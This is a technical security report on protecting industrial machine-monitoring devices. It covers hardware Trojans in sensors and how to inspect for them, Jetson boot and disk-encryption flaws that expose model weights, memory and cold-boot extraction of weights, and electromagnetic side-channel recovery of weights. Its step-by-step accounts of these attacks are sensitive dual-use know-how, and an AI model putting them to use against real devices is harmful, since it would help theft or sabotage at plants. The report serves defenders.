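Wang and colleagues say that their attack doesn't depend on when the Trojan is installed. However, they installed every Trojan themselves and built most of the added circuits on separate boards without trying to make them small. A smaller version is possible, since the Trojan in one microphone circuit took up about six by two millimetres. They didn't test whether anyone could get an altered sensor past a manufacturer's or a plant's checks.

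The skills needed and the evidence left behind depend on who makes the change.

| Who | What the person needs | Units likely to be affected | Where evidence could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Full knowledge of the circuit, and a change that survives design review and calibration | Every unit of the model | An independent check of the design |
| Chip manufacturer | Access to production masks or process settings, and a change that works despite normal variation between chips | A production run | Comparison of the chip with a trusted design file |
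| Assembler | A chance to swap parts or alter the circuit board | A batch | Differences from the parts list or from earlier batches |
| Maintenance worker | Time with the open sensor, soldering skill and free space in the housing | One or a few | Differences from other units of the same model, and the record of who serviced it |

A designer or manufacturer can reach thousands of plants but usually won't know which motor a particular sensor will end up on. Somebody also has to go to the plant later with a laser or loudspeaker. Early insertion is therefore plausible for a state or a well-organised group with people near the target, but much less plausible for a disgruntled engineer acting alone.

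Maintenance workers know exactly which motor they are working on. But anyone who can open and resolder a sensor could also loosen its cable or move it to another machine, which takes far less skill. A Trojan is worth the extra effort only if the sensor has to pass a check after the service and fail later, when the attacker chooses. Such a delayed failure suits a saboteur better than a contractor who wants to hide poor work.

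Some sensors have the amplifier, filter and converter on a single chip. A maintenance worker can't realistically alter that circuit but could replace the whole sensor with one that someone else has prepared. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Cornell University note that it can be harder to establish where parts came from in maintenance than in initial production, because replacements are common. The same concern applies to a sensor sent out of the plant for calibration.

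### What an inspection can find

An ordinary acceptance test checks whether the sensor works. A technician might put a thermometer into baths at two known temperatures and see whether the readings are right. A dormant Trojan doesn't affect these readings, and the test doesn't include the laser light that would activate it. Thummala and colleagues conclude that standard acceptance tests offer negligible protection against changes that preserve normal behaviour.

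A longer test could try possible triggers, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Playing 1,000 tones at ten volumes for ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours per sensor, and would cover only sound, with no sequences of tones. Wang and colleagues accept that varied testing can expose some triggers but consider it impractical against those that require a long signal or a particular pattern.

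Visual inspection works well against careless forgers. Control Global's *Yokogawa announcement warns of counterfeit transmitters* describes fake pressure transmitters that Yokogawa called "nearly indistinguishable" in use. The fakes had misprints such as "Tokto" for Tokyo, lacked barcodes on the packing slip and had falsely drilled holes on the underside. Someone who adds a Trojan to a genuine sensor leaves the genuine label in place, so inspectors would have to open the housing and compare the board with a photograph of a trusted unit. A dozen extra parts should stand out, but a single substituted component may not.

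Commercial testing for counterfeits may not cover tampering. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) is meant for parts such as those that can't be traced to their original maker. A 2022 presentation by CALCE, an engineering centre at the University of Maryland, said that the release then in force did not address tampered parts but that future releases would. A plant that sends sensors to a laboratory should ask whether the test plan includes tampering.

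Comparing a sensor electrically with a known-good unit can reveal changes that visual inspection misses. Wang and colleagues expect this to detect the logic-based design, because the added parts alter the circuit's electrical resistance to signals of different frequencies. They expect the effect-based design to be harder to detect this way, but they didn't test either prediction.

In *Parasitic Circus*, Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried a related method on a circuit board they had designed. Since a trusted board can be hard to obtain, they computed the expected electrical response from the design files. They added components to imitate tampering and scored each board against the expected response, with higher scores meaning a poorer match. Boards that matched the design scored between 21 and 212, and most that didn't scored above 700. However, a board with two more capacitors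 than the design scored only 60, lower than three of the six matching boards. A single threshold for all designs would either have missed this change or rejected genuine boards. Saadat Safa and colleagues add that a poor match doesn't prove tampering and needs further investigation.

Detection depends as much on the reference unit as on the measuring instrument. Comparison with an untouched spare from the same batch will reveal a change that a maintenance worker made to one sensor, but not a Trojan that the designer put in every sensor of that model, because the spare has it too.

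Inspecting the inside of a chip takes far more effort. In *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, a team at Ruhr University Bochum compared electron-microscope images of four digital chips with their design files and found 37 of 40 deliberate differences. The team missed three, all on the chip with the smallest structures, and had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit elements. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the images and found pairs of elements on all four chips that do opposite things but look the same or nearly the same. Better microscopes alone may therefore not solve the problem, although special techniques might tell some of these pairs apart. The method usually destroys the chip, so a plant can inspect only a sample of its sensors and can't install the ones it has inspected.

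Trusted sourcing means buying from the manufacturer or its authorised dealers, so fewer people handle a sensor before it arrives. In March 2026, Yokogawa warned again of counterfeit and improperly modified products from unauthorised suppliers. Trusted sourcing keeps most of these out, but it doesn't protect against an insider at the manufacturer or a change made during a later repair. US government guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components* recommends inspecting critical components before use and periodically afterwards, and writing inspection into contracts with service providers.

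Plants that inspect their equipment will find differences from the documentation, and many will have innocent explanations. In May 2025, Jacobsen and McFarlane reported for Reuters that a routine examination in Denmark had found unexplained components on circuit boards for energy equipment. The extra parts may have been there because the boards were designed for several purposes, and the industry group involved could not say whether anyone had acted in bad faith. In the United States, government laboratories examined about 30 solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the grid. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), communications in two cases did not match the documentation, and the investigators judged both differences unintentional. The documentation often lists only the functions that the manufacturer has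 activated. A plant that finds an unlisted part in a sensor should leave the unit unchanged and ask the manufacturer about the part before accusing the last person who serviced it.

Plant operators can also shield a sensor to block the trigger, without knowing whether a Trojan is there. Shielding is the only defence for which Wang and colleagues show measurements. They used metal casings against radio waves, opaque materials against light and foam against sound. A closed metal housing would protect a motor's accelerometer from lasers and most radio interference. It can't block every vibration, because the sensor has to measure the motor's vibration.

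## Reading model weights from storage and memory: the Jetson start-up flaws

On larger edge inference devices, an attacker can look for the model's weights on the disk, where the manufacturer can encrypt them, or in working memory, where they are normally unencrypted while the model runs.

### What a stolen model is worth

A thief gets a working copy of the model to use or sell. Naskar (2026) notes in *TESSERA*, a proposal for keeping weights encrypted in memory, that manufacturers increasingly treat a model as a product they license by the device or even by the run. A stolen copy avoids those fees. It also saves the work of making a similar model, which varies. Anyone could train another bearing model like that of Garavagno and colleagues from the same public recordings. A model that recognises cracked welds may be harder to reproduce, because it may have taken a plant years to collect and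 label pictures of bad welds that competitors can't download.

To run a stolen model, a thief needs the weights as well as the network's architecture, the sampling rate, the number of readings per input and the scaling applied to those readings. On a small Linux computer such as Nvidia's Jetson, all of this is usually on the same disk, so somebody who decrypts the disk gets everything needed to run the model.

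The output labels in the files also show which faults the plant looks for, the alarm thresholds show when it reacts, and the scaling constants hint at each sensor's normal range. Recovering the original training data from the weights is much harder. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) tried this with a slightly damaged copy of an image-recognition model. They generated artificial training images from the copy and had the original model classify them. The original model's accuracy on these images averaged only about half of its usual 91 per cent, and in the worst case it recognised none.

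A saboteur can test false readings on the copy as often as needed without anyone in the plant noticing, whereas every attempt on the real monitor risks an alarm. Won and colleagues created images that misled the original model and found that 97.66 per cent of them also misled a good copy. An attacker would work in the other direction, from the copy to the original, but the two models were so alike that the result should be similar. However, the researchers could change every pixel, which is more control than someone has when shaking an accelerometer or connecting a false signal to its cable. Any input that does work should also fool every other unit with the same model.

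### How a Jetson protects its disk

Jetson computers run models in robots, smart cameras and industrial machines. Secure boot is meant to keep unauthorized software from starting on them, and a separate mechanism, disk encryption, keeps people from reading the data without the device.

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. The first check needs a key that an attacker can't replace, so the device maker burns it into processor fuses that can be set only once. *Bare-Metal Secure Boot on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfBoot* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), an article from the software company wolfSSL, describes this kind of start-up process on the Jetson Orin.

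Kaiser describes the disk encryption in *Security Advisory*, a notice from the security company ONEKEY. The disk has a boot partition, which the device reads first, and a larger partition with the operating system. When the device first starts, it encrypts the larger partition with a passphrase from a trusted application, a small program inside the trusted execution environment. The person who installed the software never learns the passphrase. At every later start, a script requests the passphrase from the trusted application and unlocks the partition. The trusted application must then stop providing the passphrase, or any program that runs later could request it too.

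The boot partition stays unencrypted because the device has to read something before it has the passphrase.

If someone takes out the disk and connects it to another computer, the operating system, the programs and the model are unreadable. This protects well against a technician who pockets a replaced disk, but less well against someone who has the whole device, because the device unlocks the disk itself. It has to, since a motor monitor must restart after a power cut without anyone there to type a password. Someone who steals the monitor therefore has both the encrypted disk and the means of unlocking it. The model stays secret only if the software that runs between the release of the passphrase and the normal login works exactly as intended.

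### The flaws published in March 2026

Researchers had already found a way around part of this protection. In February 2025 Nvidia fixed a flaw, publicly listed as CVE-2024-0148, in a special start-up mode of the Jetson AGX Orin. The flaw let a person with physical access load untrusted code, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025).

On 31 March 2026 three more flaws in the Jetson software became public. The first, CVE-2026-24153, was that the trusted application for the disk passphrase wasn't disabled. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026), an entry in the Croatian security authority's database, gives it 5.2 points out of 10. The score is moderate partly because the attacker must already have an ordinary user's rights on the device, and partly because the flaw only discloses information, although stealing weights requires nothing more than disclosure.

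A person with physical access could exploit the second flaw, CVE-2026-24154, without logging in. They could pass unauthorised instructions to the software that prepares the system during start-up, and so run code, read data or alter it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), the official record of the flaw, gives Nvidia's severity rating as 7.6 (high). NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists 17 affected Jetson models, including two industrial versions.

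The US standards institute NIST, which runs the NVD database, judged the same flaw less severe and lowered its score to 6.8, or medium, in July, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026). The scores differ only because of the entry for whether the damage can spread beyond the component that contains the flaw. For a factory, the entry for physical access matters far more, because the formula lowers the score heavily if the attacker has to touch the device. With Nvidia's other entries unchanged, a version of this flaw that worked over a network would score the full 10. The lower score makes sense for a computer in a locked room, but people walk past a monitor on a motor every shift. A plant that installs updates in order of their scores will leave flaws of this type until last.

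MITRE's record also includes a CISA note that there was no known exploitation. The note dates from the day of publication, so it is weak evidence about the months that followed.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24148*, the third flaw was an insecure default setting that could expose encrypted data on all devices with the same machine ID, a number that Linux uses to tell computers apart. Devices can share an ID if somebody prepares one disk and copies it to the rest, which is a convenient way to equip a production line. The flaw affected the Xavier and Orin series. NIST rated it as open to attack over a network, so an attacker may not need physical access.

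### A further flaw in the repaired releases

Six weeks later, on 13 May, the ONEKEY team found another way to gain access while auditing a device. It worked on the releases that had fixed the March flaws. The table compares the versions that MITRE lists for CVE-2026-24154 with those in ONEKEY's notice.

| Jetson Linux branch | Affected by CVE-2026-24154 | Listed as affected by ONEKEY's flaw | First release with a fix for ONEKEY's flaw |
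|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Before 35.6.4 | 35.6.4 | 35.6.5 |
| 36 | Before 36.5 | 36.5.0 | 36.5.2 |
| 38 | 38.2 | 38.2.0, 38.2.1 and 38.4.0 | None when ONEKEY published |
| 39 | Not listed | 39.2.0 | 39.2.1 |

A plant that had updated to 35.6.4 in the spring was therefore still exposed. Older releases can be vulnerable even if they are missing from the third column. Kaiser mentions that the attack also worked on 36.4.3. Branch 38 runs only on two modules of the newest series, Jetson Thor, and their owners need to look for a release later than those in the table.

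The cause was a mistake in one of Nvidia's start-up scripts. The script read settings from an unencrypted partition, where anyone holding the device can change them, and acted on part of the text without checking it. An attacker could therefore make it run any command with full administrator rights. The commands ran so early in start-up that the trusted application was still answering requests, and the team obtained the disk passphrase from it. They confirmed that this worked on a device whose disk was already encrypted. ONEKEY rated the flaw 7.0 (high) under a newer version of the scoring system, so the score isn't directly comparable with the earlier flaw's 7.6.

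Every signature that secure boot checked was valid, because the attacker changed only the settings and left the signed script alone. A signature proves who approved a piece of code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code handles hostile input safely. An inventory that records only whether secure boot is switched on would have shown nothing wrong with these devices. The mistake resembles the one in the sensor-bus firmware that More and colleagues described, which accepts a value because it arrived over the expected wires.

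Kaiser thinks Nvidia's encryption design is sound and the weak point was a single script. That seems fair, but the design also makes such mistakes serious. Any code that runs while the trusted application is open can obtain the passphrase, so all of that code has to be correct. Ishikiriyama's employer offers a small verifier to replace one of Nvidia's larger start-up stages, which leaves less code to check but doesn't correct an error in a script that runs later.

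An attacker with the passphrase and administrator rights can write to the disk as well as copy the model. Without touching the sensor, a contractor who wants to hide poor work could raise the alarm threshold or install a model that always classifies the bearing as healthy. The attack requires restarting the device, so an unexplained gap in a monitor's messages is worth investigating even if the readings afterwards are normal.

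### Updates, stopgaps and a missing number

ONEKEY reported the flaw to Nvidia on 20 May. Nvidia confirmed in June that it could reproduce the attack. On 13 August it said it had a fix but asked for more time to inform its partners before the public. ONEKEY extended its 90-day deadline by two weeks and published on 3 September. By then Nvidia had released fixed versions for three of the four branches. The new script checks that each entry in the settings has the expected form and no longer executes text from them.

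Installing the fixed release is the main remedy, but it doesn't protect a model that somebody has already copied. A thief who already has a copy of the disk and its passphrase can still read that copy.

The attack depended on changing an option in the start-up settings menu. Where a plant can't update at once, Kaiser recommends removing the pause in which a person can open that menu and protecting it with a password. On some devices, a capable attacker can get around this by rewriting the stored settings directly. Those settings are encrypted with a key derived from one that the device maker should have burned into the processor, but if the maker left Nvidia's default in place, an attacker can produce valid settings. Kaiser therefore also advises setting the maker's own key and, ideally, the fuse that locks the processor into its secure mode.

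A factory can rarely set the key in the Jetson's fuses itself, because fuses are permanent, a mistake can make the device unusable, and the company that built the monitor around the Jetson usually controls the keys. The factory can instead ask that company which Jetson Linux release the product runs and whether the company set its own key, since an assurance that the product has secure boot doesn't settle either point.

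A search by CVE number may not turn up this flaw. ONEKEY asked Nvidia for a number several weeks before publication but still had none when it published. On 24 November, Nvidia published a bulletin covering ten flaws in Jetson and related products, one of them critical. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a memory error in video software and two other flaws, none of which matches ONEKEY's. ONEKEY's flaw could be among the remaining seven. Until Nvidia's numbering is clear, comparing the installed release with the table above is more reliable than scanning for open CVEs.

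### Why disk encryption ends when the model loads

Even if the plant has installed every update and nobody can get at the passphrase, the running device can still read the disk, which it unlocked at start-up. Disk encryption works underneath the file system, so a program that opens the model file receives it decrypted, and an administrator can copy it.

Some manufacturers encrypt the model file a second time, with a key that only their own program has, so an administrator who copies the file gets nothing useful. But the program has to decrypt the weights into working memory before it can run the model. On a Jetson, the main processor and the accelerator share the same memory chips. This saves copying data between them, but it also lets the main processor reach the accelerator's weights.

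Naskar tested this on a Jetson AGX Xavier with two image-recognition models and a small language model. With administrator rights, he located the weights in the shared memory and read them from a separate program. He recovered all three models' weights in full, byte for byte. He did not need to exploit a flaw, because the system already provides the functions he used to administrators.

The experiment was easy in some respects, because Naskar loaded the models himself, in a common research framework, and they were public models that he could have copied from the disk. It shows that the second layer of encryption on the file wouldn't have helped, since the weights in memory are the same either way, but not how an outsider would get administrator rights. In the scheme of Oesch and colleagues, someone with those rights is an attacker with software control, such as a contractor with a service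 login, who never has to open the cabinet. The flaw ONEKEY found would have given the same rights to someone with only physical access to the device.

### DeepFreeze: reading memory after the power is off

An attacker without a login can try a cold-boot attack. Working memory doesn't lose its contents instantly when the power goes off, and they last longer when the chip is colder. The attacker cools the memory, cuts the power and quickly restarts the device with their own software, which can copy what is left.

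Won and colleagues did this to a Raspberry Pi with an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, an accelerator that plugs into a USB port. They assumed the owner had set a password and encrypted both the memory card and the model. These measures did not protect the model, because the Pi had to decrypt it before sending it to the accelerator.

Won and colleagues attacked six small image-recognition models 100 times each. They recovered the architecture every time, because the Raspberry Pi stores it as structured text whose errors are easy to correct. The recovered weights had an error rate of 0.04 per cent. The copies were at most 0.5 per cent less accurate than the originals, and some did slightly better by chance. They estimated that the attack cost under ten dollars, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 dollars for the equipment used in earlier work with electromagnetic emissions.

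The attack depends on keeping the chip cold. The team recovered 99.96 per cent of the memory's contents at the lowest temperature, 99 per cent when the chip was ten degrees warmer, and 62 per cent when it was twenty degrees warmer. Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote hardly helped, because the errors tended to fall on the same bits each time. At error rates of around one per cent, as in older cold-boot research, some copied models lost up to 70 per cent of the original's accuracy.

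A thief who can still query the original model can repair such a copy. The team showed both models the same pictures and trained the damaged one to match the original's outputs. With 10,000 pictures from a different collection, the remaining loss was under 10 per cent for all six models. Repairing even a badly damaged copy gave a better result than training a network with the recovered architecture from scratch on an equal share of the data, and it generally took fewer passes through the data.

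The team informed Intel in March 2021, and Intel recommended running such models in a secure hardware enclave, an isolated area like the trusted execution environment on a Jetson. Won and colleagues point out that cheap host computers may not have one. Another remedy is to overwrite the memory at the beginning of every start-up, before any other software can read it.

The cold-boot attack on the Raspberry Pi wouldn't transfer directly to a Jetson. The Pi ran whatever software the attackers gave it, whereas a Jetson's secure boot should refuse software without a valid signature. A flaw like CVE-2024-0148, which let a person with physical access load untrusted code on an AGX Orin, removes that protection. Start-up flaws are therefore more serious than their severity scores suggest. Nobody seems to have published an attack on a Jetson that combines such a flaw with a cold boot, and it would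 also depend on whether the device clears its memory when it restarts.

### Keeping weights encrypted in memory

Some processors for servers and laptops encrypt everything they write to their memory chips. The key stays inside the processor, so a person who cools the chips or probes their connections records only encrypted data. This encryption doesn't stop an administrator from reading the data, because the processor decrypts it for any program that is allowed to read it.

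Naskar's Tessera design is meant to stop both attackers. It keeps the weights encrypted in the shared memory even while the model is running. A small circuit between that memory and the accelerator decrypts the weights and puts them in a memory inside the accelerator that the main processor can't read. Only the piece of the model in use is decrypted at any moment.

| Protection | Disk taken out | Memory chips cooled or probed | Administrator on the running device |
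|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted disk | Protected | Exposed | Exposed |
| Encrypted model file | Protected if the key is elsewhere | Exposed | Exposed in memory |
| Encrypted main memory | Exposed | Protected | Exposed |
| Tessera, as designed | Protected | Protected | Protected |

The difficulty is speed. An accelerator reads its weights in an almost continuous stream, and a circuit that waits for each piece to arrive before decrypting it would hold everything up. Tessera avoids this by doing most of the work in advance. The accelerator requests memory in blocks of 64 bytes. For each block, the circuit computes a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, from the secret key and the block's address:

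keystream = AES(key, model number and address ÷ 64)

weights = encrypted block ⊕ keystream

AES is a standard cipher, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving a one where they differ. The keystream doesn't depend on the block's contents, so the circuit can compute it while the memory is still fetching the block. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, Naskar found that the cipher, running in software, took 16.8 nanoseconds and a memory access took 43.2, so the keystream would be ready before the block arrived. If the circuit started the cipher only after each block arrived, the stream would slow to 72 per cent of full speed.

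The formula has to include the address because trained networks often contain long runs of zeros. If every block had the same keystream, a block of zeros would appear in memory as the keystream itself, and an attacker could use it to decrypt all the other blocks.

Naskar projects that the design would reduce memory speed by 1.6 per cent, but no chip with the circuit exists. He assumes that the final ⊕ step adds two clock cycles to every 128, and he leaves out competition for the memory from other parts of the system. He also calculated, not measured, that ordinary memory encryption can multiply memory traffic by up to 32, assuming that it always has to fetch 4,096 bytes at a time. That assumption looks doubtful, because although software switches encryption on and off in units of that size, a processor can decrypt much smaller pieces.

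The published formula is also incomplete. AES produces 16 bytes for each input, so a 64-byte block needs four different inputs, but the formula provides only one. A chip that followed it literally would use the same 16 bytes four times in every block, which would reintroduce, on a smaller scale, the leak that the address was meant to prevent. A chip designer could fix this by numbering the four parts, but the design still needs review by cryptographers before anyone builds it.

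To deliver the model's key to the circuit safely, Tessera gives every device a private key, stored in its fuses. The developer encrypts the model's key for one device and one signed program, and a protected part of the chip releases it only when that program requests it. A stolen file is useless on any other device. The Jetson flaws give buyers reason to be wary of relying on a signed program, because an attacker may be able to manipulate it as the ONEKEY team manipulated Nvidia's script. Someone who controls the operating system could also train a substitute model without extracting the weights, by running the genuine program as often as they like and using its outputs as training data.

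The accelerator may have to interrupt one model to run another program, which could then read the weights left in the accelerator's internal memory. Tessera has a circuit that wipes this memory before the other program runs. Naskar calculates that the wipe would take about ten microseconds on the Xavier, too short a delay for a user to notice.

Tessera encrypts the weights but doesn't detect changes to them. An attacker who can write to the memory can flip a bit in an encrypted block, and the same bit of the decrypted weight flips too. A few such changes can quietly make a model less accurate or cause it to misjudge particular inputs. For a motor monitor, that may be worse than theft. Naskar calls the lack of detection the most urgent gap to close before production and suggests adding a check code to each block, though he hasn't worked out how long the checks would take.

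A plant buying equipment in December 2026 can ask suppliers about this design but can't order it. The design needs new chips, so no update can add it to a Jetson already on a motor. It also protects the weights only on the path to the accelerator. The accelerator still has to compute with the decrypted weights, and Naskar excludes attackers who measure power draw or electromagnetic emissions.

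## Recovering weights from electromagnetic emissions: BarraCUDA and its limits

Even if the weights are encrypted in memory, an attacker can measure the chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions while it computes with them. Correlation analysis is the standard way to recover secret values from such measurements. Researchers first used it against encryption chips, where the secret may be a 16-byte key. A neural network can have millions of weights, and researchers disagree about how many of them the method can recover.

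### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

A network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The chip does this in steps and keeps a running total in a register:

new total = old total + weight × input

The chip stores the total as ones and zeros, and the energy it uses depends partly on how many of those bits are ones. An attacker who knows the inputs can therefore test each possible weight by calculating the totals it would produce, counting the ones in each total and comparing the counts with the traces. The weight whose counts rise and fall most closely with the signal is probably the right one. The correlation coefficient measures how close the match is, and is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 if there is no relation.

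Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker records one trace for each of the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. The products are 3, 6, 9 and 15. In binary, these are 11, 110, 1001 and 1111, which contain 2, 2, 2 and 4 ones. Without noise, the signal would be the same for the first three traces and higher for the fourth. The last column of the table compares each guess with the signal that the true weight produces from the same earlier total.

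| Weight and earlier total | Ones for inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 | Correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (true), starting from 0 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 5, starting from 0 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.17 |
| 6, starting from 0 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 3 (true), starting from 1 | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 6, starting from 1 | 3, 3, 3, 5 | −0.52 |

A guess of 6 fits perfectly although the true weight is 3, because doubling a binary number only moves its digits one place left and adds a zero. More inputs wouldn't help. The attacker can tell the two weights apart when the chip adds the product to an earlier total that the attacker knows. With an earlier total of 1, the true weight gives 4, 7, 10 and 16, while the guess of 6 gives 7, 13, 19 and 31. Attackers therefore recover weights in order and use each result to calculate the next total.

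Real traces also contain noise from the rest of the chip, so the attacker needs many of them. On some chips, the signal depends on how many bits change when a new total overwrites the old one, so attackers predict that number instead. The method is otherwise the same.

### How the chip affects the attack

A slow chip that does one multiplication after another is a fairly easy target. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of such a microcontroller. They recorded 50,000 traces with known weights to learn how the signal varied. They could then recover one unknown 32-bit weight exactly from 171 traces in 99 per cent of trials. The conditions were favourable, because the training traces came from the same board that they attacked. The weight was also the first of only 67 in the network, and they didn't try to recover the others.

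Accelerators are harder to attack because they multiply many weights at once. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) varied the number of parallel multipliers in a test unit they built and measured the whole chip's power draw. With one multiplier, about 20,000 traces revealed the first two weights. With eight or more, even 100,000 traces did not reveal any weight correctly. In a simulation without noise, the attack's limit was about 15 multipliers.

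Brosch and colleagues also found that the first product is a poor target on real hardware. When several multipliers receive the same input, their first products can produce identical patterns, as 3 and 6 do in the table. On the test chip, the signal from loading the next input also masked the first product's signal. The team got around this by guessing the first two weights together, which meant testing 65,536 combinations instead of 256.

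An attacker targeting a larger accelerator therefore has to place a small probe close enough to pick up only a few multipliers, because measuring the power supply alone isn't enough. In a factory, that usually means opening the device.

### BarraCUDA on two Jetson computers

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from the graphics processors (GPUs) of two small Nvidia computers, even though a GPU runs hundreds of calculations in parallel and their timing shifts slightly from one run to the next. They knew of no earlier attack that had recovered weights through a GPU's physical emissions. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

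The attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture, or has recovered it by other means, and owns an identical computer to practise on. By loading known weights into that computer, the attacker learns where to hold the probe and when each total affects the signal. The attack also assumes that the attacker can open the target and record it over many runs with different, known inputs. Horvath and colleagues removed the heatsinks from both computers to reach the probe positions, and cooled the computers with an external fan.

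The target was a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weight | 16-bit floating-point | 8-bit integer |
| Collecting traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning traces in time | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Traces needed per weight, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
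| Layers reached | First two | First only |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

An attacker can use the same traces for all the weights, so recovering more of them doesn't require more recording. But even on the Jetson Nano, the team recovered well under one per cent of the network. Another important limitation is that the weights were random numbers the team had put in, so the network had not learned to recognise anything.

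The attack stopped after one layer on the Orin Nano because its GPU adds four products to the total in a single step. In the first layer of the test network, only one of the four contained data. In later layers, every total depends on four unknown weights, which gives more than four billion combinations. An attacker can reduce this to one unknown weight by setting three of the four inputs to zero, which worked on a separate single-layer test network. In a deeper network, however, the inputs to later layers are the outputs of earlier ones, so the attacker can't set them directly. Horvath and colleagues suggest calculating inputs that produce zeros in later layers, or selecting traces in which zeros occur by chance, but had not shown that either method works in deep layers.

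Having the GPU process 16 inputs at once did little to hide the weights. It raised the number of traces needed from about 300,000 to 500,000, and the time to record and align them from two days to five.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage, but a factory can follow them only in part.

### A million weights

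At five minutes per weight, one computer would take about 9.5 years to recover a network with a million weights. The attack is therefore practical only if many computers share the work. A thousand rented computers could in principle finish in three and a half days. Horvath and colleagues said that recovering a full model was beyond their own resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

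The work can't be split perfectly across computers, though, because an attacker must recover the layers in order, and the weights within each sum in order. At this speed, a sum of 1,000 weights takes three and a half days even if other computers are working on other sums, unless they also split up the guesses for each weight.

Recovering the weights of a very small model doesn't take long. The best bearing model of Garavagno and colleagues took up less than 10 kilobytes, so it has at most about 10,000 eight-bit weights. At five minutes per weight, one computer would need at most 35 days. A company that has trained a model of this size on years of its own fault data can't rely on the 9.5 years of computing time to protect it.

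### Kraken: tensor cores and a metre of distance

BarraCUDA attacked the general-purpose part of the GPU. Newer GPUs do much of their neural-network arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (March 2026) extended the attack to the tensor cores of the Jetson Orin Nano. They used infrared images to find the right part of the chip and placed the probe over or very near it. They recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a two-layer network with 8-bit weights. They again had to choose inputs that were mostly zeros.

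Kraken gets more information from each trace. Tensor cores multiply the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so the team predicted the combined signal of all 16 totals instead of one. They could also combine signals from several moments in the same run when the chip used that weight. For one weight, combining three moments reduced the number of traces needed to about 10,000.

Kraken's average gain over BarraCUDA is less clear. Kraken gives both 300,000 and 100,000 as its average number of traces per weight. BarraCUDA also averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, so Kraken needed on average between a third as many traces and the same number, although it attacked a more difficult part of the chip at a higher clock speed. Kraken compares its average with the millions of traces that BarraCUDA needed, but that figure applies mainly to 16-bit weights on the older Jetson.

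The paper's experiments at a distance used different equipment and achieved much less. Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna up to a metre from a desktop graphics card running a small language model, with a sheet of glass in between. They assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before the target, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first in one example, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. These rankings are far better than chance, so the emissions carry some information about the weights even from a metre away. But this falls far short of recovering a whole model, and the team says that exploiting the leakage is not yet practical.

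An antenna can pick up coarser information more easily. The number of word fragments the model generated was clearly visible in the signal. Someone standing beside a device in a plastic housing might also be able to use an antenna to tell when it runs its model and for how long. According to Horvath and colleagues, metal shielding would prevent attacks from a distance. A closed steel cabinet should provide at least some shielding, though some of the signal escapes through openings for cables and ventilation.

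### Why a network is harder to recover than a key

In November 2026, three of BarraCUDA's five authors and several colleagues published a much more sceptical study, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026). They simulated the attack on trained networks using traces that contained exact bit counts and no noise, which is far better than any real measurement. They started with the first layer and carried each recovered weight forward, even if it was wrong.

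| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | – | 16 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image-recognition network | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, whereas the figure for the networks is for making a copy that recognises images as accurately as the original. Recovering a network's exact weights is much harder, and even 150,000 perfect traces were not enough to recover every weight of the eight-layer network.

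VGG-11 and ResNet-18, two older image-recognition networks, have a similar number of weights, so the number of traces needed seems to depend more on depth than on size. In VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the requirement roughly doubles with each layer, faster recording equipment will let an attacker recover only a few more layers.

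One cause is that a network is designed to discard information. A motor monitor takes in hundreds of readings and outputs one of ten labels, so thousands of different recordings have to end up as "healthy". Correlation analysis needs varied inputs, but the deeper the layer, the less its inputs vary, and many are zero. In the example with weight 3, an attacker who saw only the inputs 1 and 2 would predict two ones each time for weights 3, 5 and 6, and so could not tell them apart. A cipher, by contrast, makes its data look more random at each step.

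Random weights are a misleading test of the attack. When Qaiss and colleagues filled the eight-layer network with random weights between −5 and 5, as BarraCUDA had done, the totals became too large for the number format by the fourth layer. With smaller random weights, the totals shrank towards zero. In both cases, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. With trained weights, it recovered weights correctly much further into the network.

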